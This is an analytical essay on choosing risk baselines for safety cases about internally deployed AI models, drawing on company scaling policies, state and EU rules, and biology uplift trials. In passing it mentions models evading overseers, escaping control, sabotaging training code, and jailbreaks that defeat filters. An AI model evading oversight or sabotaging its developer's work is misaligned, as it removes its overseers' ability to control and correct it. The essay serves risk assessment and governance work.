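Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, who has defended the new approach, drew criticism in a LessWrong discussion titled *responsible scaling policy v3*. One commenter recalled that in almost every conversation on the subject, Anthropic employees had called the old policy an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. The commenter did not include Karnofsky in this criticism, because his statements had seemed clear and consistent. Another participant disagreed about Karnofsky, citing his earlier report on if-then commitments, which are promises by a developer about what it will do if a model reaches a given capability.

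The dispute matters to anyone relying on a clause in the current policy, because Anthropic can change the clause before it applies. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, a leading company will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He also expects companies to act when a model is plainly dangerous but falls short of the written definition. He accepts that rules must sometimes become more lenient but wants a much higher bar for changing them, especially when a pending event prompts the change.

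### Anthropic's Risk Reports so far

In its first two Risk Reports under version 3, Anthropic argued largely from absolute risk. In February 2026 it argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August rated overall misalignment risk as low, based on eight main claims. These include that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. None of the eight depends on a competitor being worse. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible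 that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

According to thezvi, the August report covers both marginal and absolute risk. It also discusses the benefits of Anthropic operating at the frontier, but every Risk Report must weigh benefits, so this does not show that Anthropic relied on a marginal risk argument. A company that finds the absolute risk low has little need for one. No clear public example has emerged of a Risk Report that went to the Board and the Trust for approval on marginal risk grounds, and it is hard to know how strictly Anthropic would apply the rule.

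The August report covers Model 2, a model that Anthropic intends to use only internally. thezvi reports that Anthropic describes it as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Internal-only models may become more common. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety and security measures could keep up. A pause in general release does not by itself stop internal use, and substitution arguments become weaker if employees keep using models that the public cannot get.

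### A citation that does not hold up

Delaney and colleagues cite Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) in support of their marginal standard. They state in a footnote that the policy frames its risk thresholds in terms of what a model adds to what publicly available tools can already achieve, but the thresholds in that version are not framed this way.

The thresholds in version 3.0 describe what an AI system can do. One covers systems that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. "Help" implies some comparison, but the threshold does not specify today's public tools as the baseline. The sabotage threshold depends on a model's access and abilities, not on a comparison with public tools.

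Two other passages in version 3.0 may have suggested this reading. One required Risk Reports to cover internal models that posed significant risks "above and beyond" those of Anthropic's own public models. It determined which models a report had to cover, not which risks were acceptable, and the comparison did not include other companies' products. The other was the clause on marginal risk analysis, but version 3.0 also required an analysis of absolute risk for every threat.

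Version 2.2 came closer. It required testers to show that attackers could not consistently use generally accessible systems to greatly increase their ability to cause a catastrophe "relative to other available tools". But this tested the safeguards on models that had already crossed a threshold. Version 2.2 also defined one weapons threshold by comparison with the online resources of 2023, rather than with current ones.

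Because the citation is mistaken, a company cannot use Anthropic's policy as a precedent for a safety case that reports only marginal risk. The mistake does not refute the argument for a marginal standard, which does not depend on the citation.

### Other companies' frameworks

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* explicitly allows the company to lower the safeguards it requires for a dangerous capability if another developer builds or releases a system with that capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

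The clause can apply to internal use as well as public release, because the framework covers significant agents that OpenAI uses only internally, if they substantially advance the frontier. Delaney and colleagues note that the framework calls for safeguards that withstand malicious insiders as well as outsiders. So in principle, a competitor's carelessness could justify weaker controls on OpenAI's own staff and agents.

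The conditions are hard to meet for internal use. To show that its internal safeguards are still more protective than a competitor's, OpenAI would have to know how that company monitors its employees and agents, which outsiders can rarely see. Weaker monitoring of an agent that might misbehave would also raise the overall risk, so it would probably fail OpenAI's condition.

The frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon use comparisons in different ways. The versions in the table are from February 2025, except Google DeepMind's, which is version 3.0 from September 2025. A reviewer should check for later changes.

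| Framework | What the comparison does | Does it reach internal use? |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* | Adoption of the company's protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones | Version 3.0 extends safety-case reviews to large internal deployments of models with advanced AI-research abilities |
| Meta, *Frontier AI Framework* | The highest threshold applies to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario | Yes: Meta restricts staff access to models that reach its upper thresholds |
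| Microsoft, *Frontier Governance Framework* | The risk rating considers uplift beyond current tools, including open-weight models | Indirectly, where internal safeguards depend on the rating |
| Amazon, *Frontier Model Safety Framework* | The weapons threshold counts only material uplift beyond public research and tools | Only if Amazon's promise about models it will "deploy" includes use by its own staff |

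Meta's highest threshold is very hard to reach because it applies only to a model that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. If two companies have equally dangerous models, neither model uniquely enables the catastrophe, so each company could conclude that its own model is below the threshold. This is the same problem as in the asbestos mines example. Meta's next threshold down does not require uniqueness, so a model that gives significant uplift towards a catastrophe would still face restrictions.

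Google DeepMind's framework separates the two threats better than most. Delaney and colleagues quote its concern with "high-stakes internal deployments" in which a model might undermine human control. A comparison with public tools is little help in assessing that danger, but a safety-case review can examine it directly.

### California, New York and the White House

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, has substantially identical text, according to Delaney and colleagues. Both laws require a developer to publish a framework describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. When the developer decides to use a model extensively inside the company, it must also review whether its safeguards are adequate.

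Neither law sets a minimum standard for the framework, but both require the company to follow the one it publishes. A company can therefore use a marginal-risk argument if its framework allows one. If it has promised to keep absolute risk below some level, it must keep that promise even when marginal risk is low.

Anthropic states in version 3.4 of its scaling policy that the policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain sense, and that separate compliance frameworks deal with statutory definitions such as SB 53's. A safety case could therefore satisfy the scaling policy and still breach the less familiar framework that Anthropic wrote for the law, so a reviewer has to check the case against the right document.

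SB 53 also contains a small marginal test. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes the risk from information a model provides if the public can get substantially similar information from a source other than a foundation model, the law's term for a general-purpose AI model. This exclusion lets a company cite a textbook, but not a competitor's chatbot or an open-weight model. Delaney and colleagues would allow all three as comparators. A company whose safety case follows their guide may therefore conclude that some information adds no risk, even though it still counts towards catastrophic risk under SB 53.

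The exclusion covers only information, so it does not apply to a model that carries out a cyberattack or escapes its developer's control. Delaney and colleagues point out that SB 53 can still cover a model that is no riskier than those already on sale, because the law defines its scope by the computing power used in training (more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations).

The White House accord of September 2026, a set of voluntary commitments, does not yet provide a baseline for safety cases. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that minimum standards for companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027.

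### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks from developing and using them. Delaney and colleagues note that the Act does not specify whether this includes internal use, but the Code of Practice, which explains how companies can comply, defines "use" to include a company's own use. The Code also counts the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, and requires protection against insider threats, including models that copy themselves outside the company's systems or commit sabotage.

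The Code binds only companies that have signed it, and Meta declined to. Companies that haven't signed must show that they comply with the Act in another way.

Signatories must justify in detail why the systemic risks "stemming from the model" are acceptable. This wording refers to the model's own risk, so a company that shows only that its competitors' models are equally dangerous probably hasn't met the requirement. It can still use comparisons as evidence, for example to show that an insider would gain little from the model.

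The Code lightens some duties for "similarly safe or safer models". For a model to qualify, the company must compare it with a reference model whose risks the company has good grounds to consider acceptable and whose architecture, safeguards and other details it knows well. The new model must score at most negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks and must not differ in ways that could foreseeably raise the risk. The reference will usually be one of the company's own models, because few companies know that much about a competitor's.

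This comparison is safer than one with any model on the market, because the reference model must itself be acceptable. But it will rarely help with the internal deployments that cause the most concern. A model that outperforms everything the company has released doesn't qualify because its benchmark scores are too high, nor does a helpful-only version of a public model, because its safeguards are weaker.

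The Code goes further towards a marginal standard on security. It exempts a model from its security commitment if the model is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. The reasoning is based on substitution, because a thief gains little by stealing a model that is worse than a free one. This reasoning applies less well to sabotage, since even an inferior model could corrupt the next one if it has access to the company's training code. A company that claims the exemption should still show how it prevents sabotage by its own models and staff.

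## Choosing the baseline

Whether an internal model looks dangerous can depend on the baseline. Suppose volunteers who use the internal model complete 60% of a dangerous task on paper, volunteers with the best public model complete 55%, and volunteers with only a search engine complete 20%. The uplift is 5 percentage points over the public model and 40 points over the search engine. A company that picks its baseline after seeing these results can reach whichever conclusion it prefers, so it should pick the baseline beforehand and explain its choice.

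### Six possible baselines

| Baseline | What it is good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | Measuring how far AI as a whole has raised a risk | Testers find it harder to recreate every year |
| Technology as of 2023 | Tracking the total rise over several model generations | It describes a world that no longer exists |
| Today's public models | Estimating what switching off the internal model would achieve | It moves with every release, so slow increases disappear |
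| The company's own last release | Finding what changed between two versions that the company knows well | It leaves out what other developers offer |
| A competitor's model | Checking whether an attacker has an equally good alternative | The company knows little about the model or its safeguards |
| Open-weight models | Representing what a determined person can use without filters or logs | The best ones may be weaker or harder to run than closed models |

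*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from a world without large language models. Analysts estimate each step of an attack from historical frequencies, past incidents and expert judgement, then estimate how much the models add. The method works differently for loss-of-control scenarios, which have no such baseline because they can't happen without AI. The marginal risk of autonomous misbehaviour against a pre-AI baseline is therefore the same as its absolute risk. The choice of baseline matters most for insider threats.

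Williams and colleagues use "human baseline" in another sense, for comparing a model's own performance with that of people on the same tasks. The virology benchmark on which Mythos Preview outscored human experts was this kind of comparison, so it did not measure uplift.

The company's last release is the easiest baseline to test, because the company can run both models with identical tools and safeguards. With a competitor's model, it may have to rely on published results that used different methods or exaggerated the model's performance. Williams and colleagues note that developers have occasionally collaborated on evaluations, which could help.

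OpenAI's 2025 tests of gpt-oss show that a model's marginal risk can depend on whether it is compared with closed or open-weight models. After researchers trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and cybersecurity tasks, it still did not outperform the closed model o3. But according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, it may have marginally increased the biological capabilities available from open-weight models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss scored just 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge and troubleshooting.

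So gpt-oss seemed to add no risk compared with o3. But people used o3 through OpenAI's service, where the company could filter their requests and close their accounts. Other open-weight models are the better baseline for someone who wants an unfiltered model that nobody monitors, and gpt-oss may have added a little risk compared with those.

### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, group baselines into two types. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by allowing only 2023-level technology. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. They reviewed developers' safety frameworks and found that companies don't consistently specify which type they use.

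OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses several baselines. A model meets its biological and chemical threshold if it gives novices meaningful help compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. The framework also gives 2021 as an example date for deciding whether a harm is "net new", meaning nobody could have caused it in the same way with existing tools. But the threshold for AI self-improvement uses the 2024 baseline of OpenAI's own researchers, and the clause on competitors' safeguards depends on what other companies have released.

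One threshold uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline because they predate ChatGPT, while the threshold for speeding up research needs a period in which the company knows how fast its researchers worked. A reader who sees that a model is below both thresholds may wrongly assume that the two results share a baseline. The baseline dates may also change, since Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after its model Astra neared the critical threshold for cyber capabilities.

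Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses a 2023 baseline as an example in its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses this threshold if it lets a well-resourced team do work that would "otherwise" require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. A footnote explains "otherwise" with the example of "a world with access only to the best AI models as of 2023".

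The 2023 baseline is an example, not a commitment, so Anthropic could use another without changing the policy. The year is also imprecise. A January 2023 baseline would exclude GPT-4, which OpenAI released that March, while a December baseline would include it. Strictly speaking, a world with the best models of 2023 already has modern AI. A safety case should give an exact date and name the models available then.

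Post-AI baselines have their own ambiguities. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a baseline with current AI systems might include the company's own models or only its competitors'. It might also include models that competitors are expected to release, in which case each company could behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

A post-AI baseline helps a company estimate how much safer the world would be today if it switched off the internal model. A pre-AI baseline helps show how much the risk has risen since people had no AI help. A safety case for insider threats should report both, as with the 5 points and 40 points in the opening example. The 5 points support the argument that an employee can do little more with the internal model than without it, and the 40 points show how dangerous that level of ability has become.

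### What counts as publicly available

Delaney and colleagues compare internal use with publicly available systems, but some models are hard to classify as publicly available or not. A practical test is whether the person in the threat model could get the comparison system without the company's help and use it for the harmful task. The answer can differ between an AI engineer and a contractor who manages the office.

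**A model limited to selected partners** should not normally count toward the baseline. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 essay from AI Futures, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, says that a limited release such as Project Glasswing is not public deployment. The essay is about the benefits of public release, most of which a limited release probably misses, but the same classification makes sense for a baseline because an Anthropic employee could not have signed up for Mythos Preview as a private customer. A programme that accepts most applicants from a profession is closer to a public release, at least for members of that profession.

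If the baseline is a public model with filters, the capabilities behind those filters count only to the extent that people can actually get past them. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) advises that some risk thresholds should ignore filters, because users can get around nearly all of them with jailbreaks, which are prompts or techniques that defeat a model's restrictions. This advice is cautious when a company is assessing its own new model, but ignoring the baseline model's filters has the opposite effect, because it makes the public model look more dangerous and the internal one safer by comparison.

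Suppose the 55% in the opening example came from a public model with its filters off. With the filters on, volunteers complete 25% of the task, and with the best jailbreak the testers can find, they complete 45%. The internal model's uplift is then 5 points over the unfiltered model, 35 over the filtered model and 15 over the jailbroken one. The 15-point figure is the fairest for an insider who is good at jailbreaking, and the 35-point figure for one who isn't. Nobody outside the public model's developer can use it with the filters off, so the company should not use the 5-point figure to support a claim about what the public already has.

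An open-weight model that few people can run counts toward the baseline only for those people, who probably include AI engineers. For less skilled employees, the company should check whether someone else runs the model as a service, since *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* notes that anyone who downloads a model can host, modify or redistribute it. A model that most employees can't use now may be available through a website within a few months.

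**A withdrawn model** stays in the baseline if people can still get its weights. Raman and colleagues point out that a provider can quickly withdraw a closed model by cutting off access, but cannot effectively withdraw an open-weight model after release. A closed model therefore leaves the baseline when its provider shuts it down, though dangerous instructions people already obtained from it may still circulate. If a company's safety case depended on that model, the company needs to repeat the comparison, because its own model now adds more risk than before.

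### How small increases add up

Suppose a company allows each new model to add at most 1 percentage point to the yearly probability of some catastrophe. Each generation is slightly more capable than the last, which adds 0.5 points. The company releases each generation to the public before assessing the next.

| Generation | Added over the latest public models | Result | Added over a fixed baseline | Result |
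|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 points | Pass | 0.5 points | Pass |
| 2 | 0.5 points | Pass | 1.0 point | Pass |
| 3 | 0.5 points | Pass | 1.5 points | Fail |
| 4 | 0.5 points | Pass | 2.0 points | Fail |
| 5 | 0.5 points | Pass | 2.5 points | Fail |
| 6 | 0.5 points | Pass | 3.0 points | Fail |

All six generations pass when judged against the latest public models, yet the risk rises by 3 points in total, three times the limit. This happens without anyone making a mistake in testing or hiding a result. Against a fixed baseline, the second generation just passes and the third fails.

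A moving baseline limits how much risk each generation can add, but not the total. As Krueger objected, a company can also keep each increase small by taking smaller steps. Three models that add 0.5 points each all pass, even though together they add as much risk as one model that adds 1.5 points and fails.

Risk increases faster if the company sets its limit as a percentage. If each generation may be up to 20% riskier than the last, the risk after six generations can be almost three times what it was at the start (1.2⁶ ≈ 2.99). Raman and colleagues warn that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in risk, which a percentage limit would allow.

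Several companies can raise the risk together. If three developers each add 0.5 points per generation and their contributions add up, the total rises by 1.5 points per generation, although each developer sees only its own 0.5. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep," where many models each add too little risk to cross a threshold, but the increases compound into significant growth in risk.

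Drift can also happen inside a company without any release. Delaney and colleagues note that internal models change rapidly through short-lived variants and experiments, and that insignificant changes can accumulate into a notably riskier system. Under their guide, adding a tool does not by itself require a new assessment, so they propose quarterly reports as a backstop. A company should compare each variant with the last model that had a full safety case. If it compares each one only with the previous variant, it may never see a change large enough to investigate.

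Anthropic's rule for including internal models in its Risk Reports partly protects against risk building up through small increases. The rule compares internal models with those in an earlier report, so several small increases since then can add up to a significant one. But once a new report covers the riskier model, that model becomes part of the baseline for later ones.

### The boiling frog and the race to the bottom

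Williams and colleagues describe two ways in which comparing a company's models with its competitors' can erode safety standards. In one, companies gradually weaken their safeguards through many separate decisions, each of which adds little risk and seems justified on its own. The total risk keeps rising, but this may go unnoticed because no single decision looks like the cause.

A race to the bottom can happen much faster. One developer releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards, and others weaken theirs to avoid a commercial disadvantage. The least responsible developer then sets the standard for the industry. The Frontier Model Forum is similarly concerned that irresponsible developers could shift the baseline for everyone by releasing risky models.

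One careless open-weight release can immediately change many safety cases for internal deployment. Before the release, a company might have needed strict controls on employees who use its helpful-only model. Afterwards, it could argue that those employees can download something just as dangerous, and relax the controls even though its own model and staff haven't changed.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) argues that most companies' frameworks are vulnerable to this drift because they compare new models with the current state of the art instead of with people or tools that do not use AI. The paper warns that growing potential for harm can come to look like acceptable progress. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that the lack of a common baseline across companies may worsen the problem and create a false sense of safety.

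Raman and colleagues at Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity see value in comparing a new language model with other available ones, but they advise against using only that comparison. They consider it inappropriate to compare a frontier model with every available model, because some of those models lack sufficient safeguards and could cause significant harm. They particularly oppose justifying each open-weight release by comparison with the developer's previous one, a practice they call a slippery slope.

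The advice to leave the least careful release out of the baseline is right for deciding how much risk to accept, but harder to follow when estimating what a deployment adds. If a malicious employee can download a dangerous model, a company that leaves it out of the baseline would overstate what the employee gains from the internal model. One solution is to calculate marginal risk with and without the least careful release. If the internal model adds 2 points with that release in the baseline and 30 points without it, the safety case depends almost entirely on another developer's carelessness.

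### The case against a fixed baseline

A fixed baseline keeps slow increases in risk visible, but it becomes outdated. The Frontier Model Forum argues that a standard set in 2023 could handicap a developer whose competitors use weaker safeguards, and that companies may be unable to sustain it without industry-wide or international standards. A fixed baseline also fails to account for changes in the threat landscape unrelated to AI. An attack that worked in 2023 may fail today because the target has better defences, or succeed more often because materials have become cheaper.

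Suppose one company releases an open-weight model that raises the risk of an attack 2 points above its 2023 level. A competitor then builds an equally capable model for its own staff. Measured against the 2023 baseline, the internal model adds 2 points of risk and exceeds a 1-point limit. But switching it off might barely reduce the risk of an employee carrying out such an attack, because the employee could download the open-weight model instead.

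Past baselines are also hard to reproduce. A control group in a trial run today would have to search the web without AI-written summaries, and many of its members will already have learned some of what they know from chatbots. Providers retire old closed models, so a company may be unable to test the best models of 2023. It can still run an open-weight model from that year, such as Llama 2, but that was not the most capable model at the time.

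These reasons count against using a fixed baseline alone, but they don't justify dropping it. In the example above, the company adds little to a risk that has risen by 2 points, and its board and regulator need to know both facts. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which type of baseline they use and give more information about the factors behind the risk. They also want developers to be ready to reduce the combined risk from AI by the time it becomes unacceptable, which requires someone to track the total.

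When a fixed baseline becomes too old to test, a company can replace it with a newer one. If it moves the baseline from 2023 to 2026, it should also report how much the risk rose between those years, because comparisons with the 2026 baseline will leave out that increase. Statistical agencies do something similar when they change the basket of goods in a price index, linking the new series to the old one so that the index still includes past inflation.

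The Frontier Model Forum suggests another approach, in which developers commit to safety standards as strict as the current industry baseline and share enough information for others to check their compliance. This would stop one company from falling behind the rest. It would do less to prevent a gradual decline, because a company could keep the commitment while standards fell across the industry.

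### Releasing a model moves the baseline

A company can lower the measured risk of its internal deployment by releasing the model. Suppose the yearly probability of a harm is 1.0% without the company's model, and internal use raises it to 1.1%. The company then releases the model, and public use alone brings the probability to 2.0%. Internal use now raises it only to 2.01%, because most employees who might misuse the model at work could use the public version instead.

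| | Risk without internal use | Risk with internal use | Marginal risk of internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | 1.0% | 1.1% | 0.1 points |
| After release | 2.0% | 2.01% | 0.01 points |

The marginal risk of internal use has fallen by 90%, while the total risk has nearly doubled. The company has added no safeguards to its internal systems.

The reporting guide by Delaney and colleagues would require a report on a system only if it poses a higher risk than any system the developer has already released publicly. Releasing a model can therefore take its internal use out of scope, although helpful-only versions stay in scope. The guide's three examples of riskier systems do not include one with wider access to the company's infrastructure, but its general test would cover such a system. So a company should not assume that a released model is out of scope if staff have given it access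 to training code.

Releasing a model can also be a good idea. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that the gap between internal and public models should be small. Its argument is about AI takeover. When a company uses a model internally to automate AI research, the model helps build a more capable successor and so shapes the successor's goals. If those goals are dangerous, checking the successor just before its public release is probably too late.

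According to the essay, holding back the release also has drawbacks. The public and policymakers have less chance to understand what AI can do, a few organisations gain more power, and outside researchers lack tools that could help them with safety work. The essay tentatively recommends against delaying public deployment without also slowing development and internal deployment. A footnote goes further and suggests that developers should release models nearly capable of automating AI research before using them internally for that research.

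The essay acknowledges that delaying release probably reduces the near-term risk of catastrophic misuse, particularly from biological weapons, where attackers may have a greater advantage over defenders than in cybersecurity. Public models also help other developers speed up their own AI research, which the essay describes as plausibly the biggest downside of release. It concludes, with considerable uncertainty, that the benefits of release probably outweigh these harms.

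Both the essay and the marginal standard give companies a reason to release models. The benefits the essay describes depend on what people do with the model, such as studying its flaws or preparing defences, but marginal risk falls whether the release helps people or harms them. In the example above, the company could cite its 0.01 points even if the release were a disaster.

Delaying a release has the opposite effect. The essay reports that the US government placed export controls on Claude Fable and restricted the public deployment of GPT-5.6. Such measures can leave a company's staff with a model that outsiders cannot use, so the marginal risk of internal use is higher than it would have been after a release. This increase reflects a real difference in what an insider could gain, so a safety case should include it.

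To keep its own release from lowering its measured marginal risk, a company can leave its own models out of the baseline and assess public and internal use together. In the example, the two raise the risk from 1.0% to 2.01%, or by 1.01 points. The company can still separately report the 0.01 points that internal use adds after the release. That figure is the right one for deciding whether to end internal use at that point, but it shouldn't be the only one in the safety case.

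### Recording the baseline

A company should write down its baseline before the comparison, in enough detail for someone else to recreate it. At a minimum the record needs the exact version of each model, the date, and whether its safeguards were on or off. An invented record for an insider-threat comparison might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Comparator | gpt-oss-120b, original downloadable weights |
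| Date | Tested on 12 October 2026; availability checked the same day |
| Safeguards | Off: testers removed the refusal training by further training |
| Tools | Web search and a coding environment, the same as for the internal model |
| Who could use it | Anyone able to rent a suitable server |
| Fixed baseline | Web search without AI, plus the best open-weight model of 31 December 2023 |
| The company's own models | Left out, with a second result that includes them |
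| Repeat the comparison if | The internal model changes materially, or a stronger public model appears |

If the safeguards were on, the record should describe any jailbreaks the testers tried and how often they worked. If the comparator is a closed model, the record should name the version the provider was running on the day of the test, because providers can change a model without changing its public name. Delaney and colleagues also ask for a technical annex with the prompts, scoring criteria and scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task).

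Tse and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts of an assessment after a material change in a model's training, architecture, tools or form of release. Their advice concerns the developer's own model, but it applies to comparators too. If a provider withdraws a closed comparator or strengthens its filters, the public loses a capability that the company's staff still have, and the old comparison will understate the marginal risk.

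## Testing how much the internal model would help a malicious insider

An employee who wants to plan an attack can use public AI models at home, so those models are the natural baseline for judging an insider threat. A company can give two groups the same task, one with public tools and the other with those tools plus the internal model, and compare how well they do. This test covers only the insider's means, not motive or opportunity.

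### The evidence to collect

Delaney and colleagues ask for three kinds of evidence about an insider's means.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled uplift studies on biological, chemical or cyber tasks | How much better people do with the internal model | Whether the result holds for an insider with more time and different skills |
| Dangerous-capability benchmarks beside public models' scores | Whether the internal model can answer or do more than public ones | Whether a person could turn the higher score into harm |
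| Refusals and jailbreak tests | Whether an authorised employee can easily get harmful help | Whether the employee could disguise the request or switch to a helpful-only model |

Uplift studies come closest to measuring what an insider would gain, but they take a long time. The guide therefore calls for one only after a significant advance in capability, and a company may cite a recent study that still applies. Benchmarks are much quicker, so a company can run them on every new version and treat a jump in scores as a reason to repeat the study.

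A model's refusals are weaker evidence that it is safe to deploy to employees than to customers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that insiders can bypass verification, authorisation and monitoring, which makes the model's own safeguards less effective. An employee can also claim to be running a safety test, which is often true at an AI company. Anthropic found that its Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it cannot verify. The ordinary model's refusal rate is irrelevant for staff who can use a helpful-only version.

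### Biologists with Mythos Preview

The virology trial in the Mythos Preview system card is close to the study that Delaney and colleagues describe, and they cite it as an example. Biologists with a helpful-only Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures out of 18, against 6.6 for those with Opus 4.6. The trial also included six people with only the internet, and five runs in which Mythos Preview worked alone as an agent with extra tools.

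Anthropic reports that the Mythos Preview group did significantly better than the internet group, but says only that it did better "on average" than the Opus 4.6 group. A marginal-risk argument depends mostly on the comparison with Opus 4.6, because an insider could have used that model anyway. The best protocol from the Mythos Preview group and the best from the Opus 4.6 group each had two critical failures. A malicious employee needs only one good protocol, so this tie matters as well as the gap between the averages, although the best result in a group of ten or twelve depends a lot on luck.

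The runs without people averaged 4.0 critical failures, and their scores fell between the 50th and 83rd percentiles of the people who used Mythos Preview. The participants' doctoral training therefore seems to have added little to what the model could do alone. This is worrying for an AI company, where an engineer may know no virology but can easily set up an agent.

Anthropic did not design the trial to measure marginal risk. It set an absolute threshold, and would have considered the result notable if the Mythos Preview group had averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures. Anthropic also says it measures uplift against the tools of 2023. A company could reuse the data in a marginal-risk case, but it would need to set a limit on the gap between the internal model and the public one.

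In a second trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview for up to 16 hours to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. Graders found no plan that both benefited greatly from the model's help and was likely to succeed, and they judged the results consistent with those of earlier models. No comparison group used another model, so the trial provides some evidence about absolute capability but very little about marginal risk.

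### Novices in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps people with hands-on work. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous content. Over eight weeks, participants worked without guidance on five tasks that modelled the process of making a virus.

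Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). But the 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to AI more than doubling it.

The researchers designed the trial assuming success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The tasks proved much harder than expected, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

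Partial progress was more informative. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps, and 68.8% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without it. After seeing the results, the researchers added an analysis that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI probably helped a little.

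This trial is weaker evidence about insiders than its size suggests. The comparison group had no AI at all, so the trial measured the benefit of AI as a whole rather than the benefit of adding one model to those already available. The participants were also ordinary users with four hours of training in using the models, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image for analysis. An AI company's employees would probably get more out of the same models. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, and the models they tested are now more than a year old.

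Tests on a computer, where a model can supply the answers and nobody has to do lab work such as keeping cells sterile, have produced much larger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a study of 57 novices who answered written questions or did coding tasks. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares trials on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, gives a 4.16-fold gain in accuracy for a study of that size and type.

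*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* advises against directly comparing results from such different kinds of study. It recommends measuring separately how much a model helps people to find information, plan, troubleshoot, carry out physical work and recover from failure, with separate results for people with different levels of expertise. Most technical staff at an AI company are experts in software and novices in biology. A cyber trial should therefore recruit skilled programmers, while a biology trial should recruit people who are good at using AI but know little virology. Results from a computer-based test also apply better to hacking than to biology, because real hacking is done on a computer.

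### Why "no significant uplift" does not show safety

Many uplift trials are far too small to support a claim of no added risk. The trials listed in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* include an Anthropic laboratory study with eight people, which found no evidence of uplift, and a pilot by another group with five people in each arm.

In a hypothetical trial, a company gives 60 people the best public model and another 60 people both that model and the internal one. 18 people in the first group succeed (30%), compared with 21 in the second (35%). The difference is 5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −12 to +22 points. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large more than half the time, so the company could truthfully report no significant uplift, even though the internal model might raise an insider's success rate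 by 20 points.

The company needs a non-inferiority test, which reverses the burden of proof. Before the trial, it sets a non-inferiority margin, the largest increase over the comparator that it will treat as not meaningful. It can claim safety only if the whole interval lies below that margin. With a margin of 10 points, this trial fails because the interval extends to 22. It would also fail the more lenient one-sided 5% test, which uses the top of the 90% interval, about 19 points. The result doesn't show that the model is dangerous either, because the trial was too small to settle the question.

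For a one-sided 5% test with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of passing if the assumed success rates are right, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

**n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (margin − true difference)²**

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true success rates with the public and internal models.

| True success, public model | True success, internal model | Margin | People per group |
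|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 10 points | about 260 |
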